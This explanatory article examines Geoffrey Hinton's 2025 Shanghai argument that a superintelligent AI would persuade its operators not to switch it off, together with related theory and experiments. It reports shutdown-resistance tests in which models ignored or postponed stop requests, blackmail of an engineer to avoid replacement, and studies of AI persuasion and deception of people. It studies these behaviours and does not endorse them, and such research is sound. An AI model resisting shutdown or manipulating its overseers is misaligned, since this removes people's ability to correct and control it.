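# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that switching off a smarter-than-human AI is unrealistic

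## What Hinton said in Shanghai and how Chinese media reported it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Present-day AI builds on his 1980s research on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work of this kind. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he also left because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. He has warned about the dangers of AI ever since.

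On 26 July 2025, Hinton spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, an annual event that combines a large trade fair with policy talks. Near the end of his speech, he rejected the common reassurance that people can switch AI off if it becomes dangerous. He said this is unrealistic once AI is smarter than people, because the AI will persuade whoever is at the controls to leave it running.

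Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by announcing a Chinese-led body for international cooperation on AI. A few days earlier, President Donald Trump had published a low-regulation strategy meant to secure American dominance in the field, as Dawn noted in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). This was Hinton's first trip to China to speak at a public event, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), and he stood throughout his address because back trouble makes sitting nearly impossible for him. He called the speech "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", a title he has used for nearly all his talks since leaving Google, according to Dong (2025) in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*.

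### The closing passage

Most of the speech was about how language models work. Hinton described a tiny model he built in 1985 to predict the next word in a sentence, and called today's large models its descendants. He compared words to Lego bricks that change shape to fit their neighbours. Then he contrasted brains with digital systems. He said a person can pass on only about 100 bits of information in a sentence, whereas many copies of one neural network can each learn something different and pool the results directly. If the machine running the software is destroyed, the software can also run again on other hardware, as long as someone keeps a copy.

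He then turned to superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than the best people at nearly all mental work, including persuasion. He said almost every expert expects people to build AI more intelligent than themselves. People have never been the less intelligent party, so he suggested they think of chickens on a farm, which cannot understand the humans who keep them.

The argument about the off switch starts with AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions in several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent must be able to form subgoals, which it seeks because they help with its main goal. Hinton had explained the idea in English seventeen days before the Shanghai talk, in an interview that Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). For someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America, getting to an airport is a subgoal.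 Some subgoals are useful for almost any task. An agent has a reason to stay on, because it can't finish its work if it no longer runs, and a reason to seek control, because more control lets it get more done. In Shanghai, Hinton told his audience that agents would want to stay on and to gain more control.

He then turned to the people who think they can simply switch such agents off when they become too clever. An off switch here is any means of stopping an AI system, from a software command to cutting the power; news reports often call it a kill switch. Hinton's objection was that the AI would persuade its operators, the people who run the system and have the power to stop it, to leave a working switch alone. He compared the operators to three-year-olds and the AI to an adult, who would find them easy to manipulate. People have since read more into this passage, but Hinton did not argue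 in it that the AI would disable the switch or hide from it.

Hinton then compared people to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The cub is cute, but the owner needs to be sure that it won't kill him when it grows up, so he must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. Hinton said that getting rid of AI is not an option because it is too useful in medicine, education, climate work and the search for new materials, and it makes every industry more efficient. If one country gave it up, he said, others would not. He concluded that people have to find a way to train AI not to harm them, and admitted that nobody yet knows how.

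Hinton proposed an international network of AI safety institutes. He did not expect countries to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos meant to sway public opinion, because their interests in those areas conflict. He argued that their interests coincide on preventing an AI takeover, and compared this to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Each country could do the research on its own territory and share the results without giving away its lead, he argued, because the techniques for making an AI benevolent "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter" (China Daily, *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, 2025). He had signed a joint statement on AI safety in Shanghai just before the conference.

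### The wording and its translations

Hinton spoke in English, but many of the English quotations in circulation seem to have been translated into Chinese and back. The most influential version, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), from the Shanghai business news service Yicai, gives most of the closing passage as direct speech. It says the tiger's owner must "either train it so that it doesn't attack you, or eliminate it". In RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, the owner must train the cub "so it never wants to kill you" or "get rid of it". They cannot both be transcriptions. RT's sentence sounds like Hinton, who in the spring had talked about a cub that might "want to kill you". Yicai's "attack" and "eliminate" correspond closely to the verbs in the Chinese reports, 攻击 and 消灭.

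Yicai's quotations are most likely Chinese renderings of Hinton turned back into English, which makes them decent evidence of what he argued but poor evidence of his exact words. A second sign of this is that, according to Jin and Qian, Hinton listed agents' two aims as survival and then "to achieve the goals we assign to them". But achieving the assigned goal is the main goal, and Hinton usually lists the subgoals that follow from it. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him at a conference in Las Vegas that August, where he gave the first subgoal as "to stay alive" and the other as "to get more control". The Yicai version omits the word "subgoal" and moves control into a separate sentence. An interpreter or translator working quickly could easily make those changes.

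This matters because other outlets repeated the wording. Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* has the same "attack" and "eliminate" sentence. TMTPost, a Chinese technology publisher, ran a text so close to Yicai's that it also dates Hinton's Turing Award to 2019, a year later than most reports do. The same phrase appearing in several outlets therefore doesn't show that several reporters heard it. RT's article also needs some caution, since it wrongly says Hinton won the Nobel Peace Prize.

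The sentence about switching off exists in at least five forms:

| Version | On switching the AI off | What the AI does to people | Comparison with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese news summary | Unrealistic (不现实) once AI has become smart | Will persuade (劝说) those operating the machine | None |
| Chinese transcript circulating online | Unrealistic when AI becomes too strong | May manipulate (操纵) people, and persuade those in control | An adult manipulating a three-year-old |
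| Jin and Qian | Unrealistic when agents are smarter than people | Will "manipulate and persuade the operators" | People are three-year-olds, agents are adults |
| Pandaily | AI gives people no chance to "pull the plug" | Will persuade people not to do it | A three-year-old setting rules for adults |
| RT | "Turning it off" will not be an option | Not mentioned | People are three-year-olds, AI systems are adults |

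All five versions agree on the conclusion, and four of them agree on the reason. They differ on whether the AI persuades or manipulates. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or decides by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. An AI that gave its operators a sound argument for leaving it on would persuade them without manipulating them, and they might be right to listen. The comparison with three-year-olds suggests that Hinton had manipulation in mind. The versions also differ in confidence, since the Chinese transcript has "may" (可能) where the others have "will". Without Hinton's own English for that sentence, it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the difference.

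Pandaily's version is the most vivid and probably the loosest. It is presented as a direct quotation, but no other version has Hinton mentioning a plug. The other versions describe the three-year-old as a target of manipulation, while Pandaily's describes him as wanting to make rules that adults can ignore, which makes the comparison more about authority than persuasion.

Every version except the short form 关掉AI不现实, "switching off AI is unrealistic", keeps the condition that the AI has already become smarter or more powerful than people. The short form is false, since operators stop AI systems every day. The full claim is a prediction about a superintelligence, so experience with today's software does little to confirm or refute it.

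### Earlier versions of the remark

Chinese readers encountered the argument as news, but Hinton had been making parts of it for about two years. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his warning that rogue AI could manipulate people. The Chinese newspaper Global Times later recalled another of his remarks, that AI could learn manipulation from reading novels and that even systems unable to act directly could get people to act for them. That remark already contains the core of the Shanghai claim, that an AI able only to talk can still get things done through the people it talks to.

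Hinton was comparing AI to a tiger cub by April 2025. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he called the comparison the best way to understand the situation emotionally. He said owners should worry unless they can be sure that the grown animal is "not gonna want to kill you". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and called the figure a "wild guess". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, made a similar comparison on a World Economic Forum podcast, describing a cute baby tiger that might grow up dangerous or friendly.

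Most of the Shanghai argument was already present in Hinton's interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 9 July 2025. Hinton said that language models were already "very good at persuading people to do things" and cited a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off. "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you," he said, in Digital Watch's transcript. The Shanghai speech added the choice between training the tiger and getting rid of it. Hinton had presented the cub as a reason to worry in April, but in Shanghai that July he used it to argue for a particular kind of research, addressing the governments that would have to pay for it.

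### Coverage and replies in China

Jin and Qian led with the danger in their headline. They reported the switch-off argument in full and added that Hinton had earlier suggested spending at least a third of computing resources on keeping AI in line with human intentions. Pandaily also featured the argument prominently. It reported that the warnings quickly went viral on Chinese social media, and that Chinese reporters summed them up with the idiom 养虎为患, "to raise a tiger and invite trouble". The idiom fits Hinton's analogy closely, but it is used to criticize someone who has let a danger grow, and it leaves out the half of the analogy in which the owner trains the tiger.

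Other reports did not mention the off switch. In *WAIC2025*, published in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, Song Jing and Chen Cun (2025) reported that general AI might escape control and cause a disaster, and that people must therefore "educate AI to be good" (教育AI向善). They quoted Hinton's comparison with raising children: the methods for making a child clever differ from those for making it good, but everyone wants good children. China Daily reported the tiger cub analogy and the hope for international cooperation. Sixth Tone also reported the analogy, then turned immediately to companies embracing "AI for Good".

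There is little evidence that some Chinese outlets omitted the off-switch remark for political reasons. The Chinese government had just proposed a global AI organisation, so Hinton's call to cooperate was more useful to it than his doubts about human control. But the outlets that omitted the remark still reported the fear behind it, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also included the tiger cub comparison without the remark. The reason may be length, since the comparison fits into one sentence and the argument about operators takes several.

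The fullest Chinese discussion was *数字智能是否会取代生物智能?*, by Chen Zishuai and Li Jing, which Global Times published in August. It used the title of Hinton's speech and presented his views alongside those of his critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, considers current AI systems dumber than cats and the idea that they threaten humanity absurd. Zhong Xinlong, who heads AI research at a future-industries centre of the CCID research institute, thought that science fiction had led the public to imagine an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, and that part of the debate had turned into selling anxiety. He warned against both too little worry and too much, but his main concern was that China could miss a valuable window for development if it adopted restrictive measures out of excessive fear of distant and still unclear theoretical risks.

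Liu Shaoshan, who directs a centre for embodied intelligence at a research institute in Shenzhen, told Chen and Li that Hinton holds a functionalist view of intelligence, on which any sufficiently complex information-processing system might one day develop something like consciousness. On the opposing view, consciousness is tied to life, emotion and moral judgement, and more algorithms and data could never produce it. Liu also asked whether a system able to refuse human instructions would still be a tool.

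The article did not include Hinton's switch-off argument, and neither Zhong nor Liu answered it. Zhong's objection is about the drawbacks of precautions, and someone could accept it while agreeing with every step of Hinton's argument. Liu's question about consciousness is legitimate, but Hinton's argument in Shanghai was about goals and subgoals. It requires an agent to have a task and recognize what would interrupt it, but not to have inner experience.

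Dong Ting of Tsinghua University questioned the other half of Hinton's speech, his hope that countries would cooperate. Hinton's plan assumes that a shared interest in survival will lead countries to share what they learn. Writing in September 2025, Dong described delegates who nod gravely at such warnings and go back to competing once the panels end, and asked why, if the threat is truly existential, even survival cannot unite humanity. Dong proposed that defining AI risk has itself become a field of competition. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its expertise in regulation, and China's phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong did not conclude that the risks are unreal, and still wanted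 technical research and practical safeguards. But if Dong is right, Hinton's network of institutes faces an early problem, because its members would first have to agree on what they are trying to prevent.

Another visitor, Richard Sutton, dissented most bluntly. Sutton, also a Turing Award winner, is a founder of modern reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). He told a conference on Shanghai's Bund on 11 September 2025 that fear of AI is "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that ...", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His charge is about motives and does not answer the argument about operators. It would also carry more weight against companies that sell safety than against a retired professor who left his employer to speak freely.

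Chinese outlets have continued to cover Hinton, with some change of emphasis. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), based on an American interview of 6 October 2026, described him as more specific than in 2023. He still held that AI will not stop, but he now wanted developers of the most advanced models to prove them safe before release, as makers of new drugs must, and thought that only a year or two might remain to prepare. Two weeks later, ITHome's *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026) reported his view that present models are already conscious and that people must get along with AI or "we're done for". The site added that not every "godfather of AI" is so pessimistic, and cited LeCun, who calls talk of AI consciousness an illusion and predictions of human extinction out of touch with reality.

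## Why a smarter AI would resist being switched off

Hinton never set his argument out as a list, but it has five steps:

1. The AI pursues goals.
2. Switching it off would defeat most of those goals.
3. The AI understands this.
4. The AI is better than people at influencing people.
5. So it will use that influence to stay on.

Hinton argued for the first two premises when he explained agents and their subgoals. He assumed that the AI would understand what a shutdown means for its goals, which is hard to deny of a system defined as smarter than people. He also largely assumed its superior influence. His comparison with three-year-olds illustrates that premise but gives no evidence for it, though he added in his July interview that language models are already good at persuading people. The conclusion also requires that the AI have no other goal strong enough to outweigh staying on. Hinton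 did not state this assumption, and a critic who rejects it can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Survival as a subgoal

The claim that switching an AI off would defeat most goals it could have is much older than Hinton's warnings. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), is the best-known early version and appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against its goal, and the robot will act to prevent the shutdown.

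Omohundro later applied this to roboticists who tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that a robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, even by murder, because a goal about chess doesn't rule murder out. He allowed that an AI whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to resist, but in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he set such goals aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

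Omohundro also argued that advanced AI will pursue goals consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. He expected that an AI able to modify itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economics, which always picks the action with the highest expected value. This claim is about where self-improving systems end up, and it fits less well with today's language models, whose behaviour can change with the wording of an instruction.

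In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This incentive follows from the task, and Russell stressed that it is neither innate nor something people put into the machine. The robot need not fear death or feel anything, and it could be indifferent to its own existence once it has delivered the coffee.

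That argument is also the usual reply to Yann LeCun. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him, when he led AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly argues that people who expect resistance are treating AI too much like an evolved organism, whereas a properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control. LeCun is right that AI has no evolved survival instinct, but Russell's robot doesn't need one to resist. The point about conditional goals is stronger, because an AI whose goal is "fetch the coffee unless told to stop" gains nothing by preventing the order from being carried out, though it might still gain by making sure nobody gives the order.

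Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in the New York Times in 2019. She argued that human intelligence is a closely integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from its reasoning. On this view, the fear of a brilliant machine that single-mindedly pursues a crude goal may not be coherent. She may be right about human minds, but AI developers are not copying them, and a system can be very good at working out how to achieve a goal without having a person's reasons to question it.

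### The off-switch game

If the danger comes from the goal, a different kind of goal might remove it. Russell proposed building machines that aim at whatever people value but are unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this into a simple game between a person and a robot with a plan. The robot can carry out the plan at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

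Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI thinks its plan is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a person who knows the plan's true value, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so deferring has the highest expected value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

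Now suppose the AI talks her into always saying yes. Her answer no longer depends on whether the plan is good, so the bad plan goes ahead too and the value falls back to −2. An AI that is unsure what people want therefore does worse by persuading them, because it loses the information it needed from them.

An AI with a fixed goal can gain more by persuading a person not to stop it than by deferring to her. Suppose the AI is certain that its plan is worth +10 by its own measure, but the person judges the plan by hers and would stop it four times out of ten. Deferring to her is then worth 6 to the AI on average, while persuading her to let the plan go ahead is worth 10.

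| What the AI does | Unsure what people want | Certain of its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who decides freely | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades the person always to say yes | −2 | 10 |

Hinton's claim concerns an AI with a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for an AI that is trying to learn what people want, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the AI has any doubt about whether its plan is good, even if it is very confident that it is.

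Human error weakens the result a great deal. Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average, while deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 9. If she judges wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the AI does better without her once she errs more than about 18 percent of the time. If the AI is 99 percent sure of its plan, that threshold falls to about 2 percent.

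Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and derived a formula for the AI's incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the AI expects from its plan, and σ² measures how unsure it is of that value. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to approve as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has a stronger incentive to ask her when it is less sure of the plan's value and when she is better at telling good plans from bad ones. If she approves everything, E[π′] is zero and the AI has nothing to gain by asking her.

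Their example of a person who errs is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Hinton also compared operators to three-year-olds, and together the two comparisons raise a problem for Russell's proposal. The further an AI surpasses people, the more their decisions look to it like a toddler's, so even an AI that wants only what is good for them may keep the switch out of their reach. That would be fine if the AI were right about what is good for them, but if it were wrong, nobody could correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person reasons imperfectly, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

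The game has other limits. Doubt makes an AI less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot in the game is designed to aim at people's good, and Hinton complained in Shanghai that nobody yet knows how to train an AI to be like that.

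### The missing premise

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the weakest step in the argument, from "staying on would help" to "the AI will try to stay on". An AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Even if staying on serves one goal, it may not serve them all on balance. Thorstad adds that arguments for existential risk depend on the AI resisting even when its actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

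His counterexample is his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but still stop when asked. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is going badly wrong, so an AI that cares about the outcome should take it seriously.

Thorstad uses this against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under some standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that this assumption would hold for an AI with any respect for people, because such an AI would care about defying them.

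Thorstad makes a similar objection to a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that training determines an AI's values only in situations it has already encountered, and that every set of values consistent with its training is equally likely. On these assumptions, most of those sets of values favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that current AI models generalize much better than this, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

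These are good objections to the view that resistance follows from logic alone. They matter less to Hinton, who wanted research on training because he thought the outcome depended on it. Thorstad's examples also mostly begin after someone has asked the AI to stop. In Hinton's scenario, the AI persuades its operators not to ask, or to withdraw the request, which Thorstad's obedient dog cannot do.

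Thornley and others want to remove the subgoal of staying on by training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, while still doing as well as they can in whatever time they get. Thorstad describes tests in simple grid worlds where agents collect coins and can prolong the game by pressing a button. The trained agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, since a longer game often means more coins. The objection is fair, but a company might accept some loss of performance to get an AI that has no preference about when its operators switch it off.

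### Shutdown tests on current models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported that some of the thirteen models tested in 2025 interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to ambiguous instructions, and Thorstad notes that clearer ones eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Both explanations count against a fear of death, but they are consistent with Russell's example of a coffee robot that resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish. The effect of clearer instructions does suggest that, in current models, obedience can outweigh the subgoal of staying switched on.

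Newer models mostly comply with requests to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such a request into records of AI agents working on programming tasks and observed what seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent, but no model complied every time.

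When the researchers removed the signature check, the rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Fable 5. Some of this may be sensible caution, since an agent that ignores an unverified order to stop may just be hard to trick. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

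The more telling failures are those in which a model confirmed the order and carried on, which made up 61 percent of the failures in the developers' sessions. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it on the grounds that its work was "complete and unsubmitted". That is close to what Omohundro's argument predicts, on a very small scale. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and about half of the failures on the first benchmark came with no stated reason.

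None of this tests Hinton's prediction directly. Biyani and colleagues point out that an AI would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and an AI with its own goals from training might resist more. The blackmail experiment that Hinton cited in July comes closer to his scenario because the model put pressure on a person.

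### How good is the tiger analogy?

Hinton's tiger cub analogy is accurate in two ways. The owner controls the cub only while he is stronger than it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave as an adult. The cub also becomes harder to get rid of as it grows, and by the time the danger is obvious, the owner may be unable to act.

The tiger analogy is misleading about motives. A tiger attacks because of instincts its owner did not give it, whereas an AI's reason to stay on would come from the work its developers set it. People who picture a tiger are likely to reply, as LeCun does, that machines have no such instincts. That is a good objection to the analogy but a poor one to the argument about subgoals. Training also gives developers more influence over an AI than an owner has over a wild animal. Thorstad prefers to compare AI to his dog, who is sometimes disobedient but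 "will not eat me", though the dog, unlike the AI Hinton describes, will not become smarter than its owner.

A tiger's owner can also have it killed. Hinton noted that people cannot do the same with AI, but he was talking about AI as a technology. Operators could switch off one dangerous system and keep the others, so being unable to eliminate AI does not mean they would be unable to stop a particular system.

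The most important difference is that a tiger can't talk. Its owner is safe as long as the cage holds. In Hinton's scenario, the cage is strong enough, but the AI persuades its owner to open it by giving him what sounds like a good reason.

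## Whether an AI could talk its operators out of it

Suppose an operator has a working switch and a good reason to use it. The AI has the easier task in the conversation, because it keeps running as long as she does nothing. It might offer an honest argument, for example that a hospital depends on it and a shutdown tonight would do more harm than one in the morning. It might lie about what it has been doing. It might appeal to her sympathy, offer her something or threaten her. It could also try to influence other people instead, such as customers or a manager who can overrule her.

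*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats deception as a form of manipulation but separates coercion from it, because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. In 2025 Anthropic found that models placed in a fictional company sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. This is coercion rather than persuasion, since a blackmailed engineer may still be sure that the model should be replaced.

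### Contests between AI and human persuaders

The best measurements of how persuasive current models are come from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

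The human persuaders were skilled. Some had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The top-performing experts won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
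|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

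Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Speed is a real advantage, but it differs from an adult's advantage over a small child, which comes from understanding the child better than he understands himself.

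In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for Hinton's scenario than for elections, because an AI trying to avoid shutdown only needs the operator to hesitate at the moment of decision, and it can talk to them again the next day.

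### Falsehoods, and what happens when people notice them

In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In the more successful training method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade the person most, and the system sent that one. This made a small open model roughly as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

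When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. This may be because a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent information was no more convincing than one told to use real facts.

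An operator can't rely on noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Watching for manipulative language may not help much either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed minds.

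People become warier of an AI when they catch it in an error or a lie. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Most had a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Claude's false arguments reduced accuracy to 55.1 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for people who took the quiz alone.

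But Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each one after that. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Operators who work with an AI for months would have many more chances to catch it lying. But if the AI told its first lie on the day of the shutdown, they would have had no earlier lies to catch.

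It is less clear how much knowing the person helps. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage over people. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. In the Science experiments, personal information added less than half a point on average. But an AI that had read years of an operator's messages would know far more about her than the AIs in these studies knew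 about the people they tried to persuade.

### From opinions to operators

The participants in these experiments had no duty to perform, no training and no colleagues to consult. They did not know their persuaders and risked a pound at most. Moving 13 points towards a policy is also a much smaller step than ignoring a shutdown procedure. Operators could be harder to persuade because they have rules and one another, or easier because they may have come to trust the AI after years of good advice.

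Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged this threat but not studied it systematically, and that opinions differ on how well AI persuasion would work in different settings. They cite a recent evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Those people were somewhat like operators, since the model needed their approval. The episode is better evidence that a model will try to persuade its operators than that it would succeed.

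A game from 2002 comes closer to Hinton's scenario. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Each volunteer was sure he would refuse, and would receive $10 in the first game or $20 in the second if he did. The two players typed to each other for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, explaining in an email that July that he didn't want readers telling themselves, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that."

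Yudkowsky says he later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. A later player, Tuxedage, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. So some people who expect to refuse end up letting the AI out while others don't, and without transcripts no one can tell what made the difference. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote after the second game also put more pressure on gatekeepers than most workplaces would, since gatekeepers must keep talking and may not consult friends or a committee. But a player who lets the AI out loses only money, and a real operator would have much more reason to refuse.

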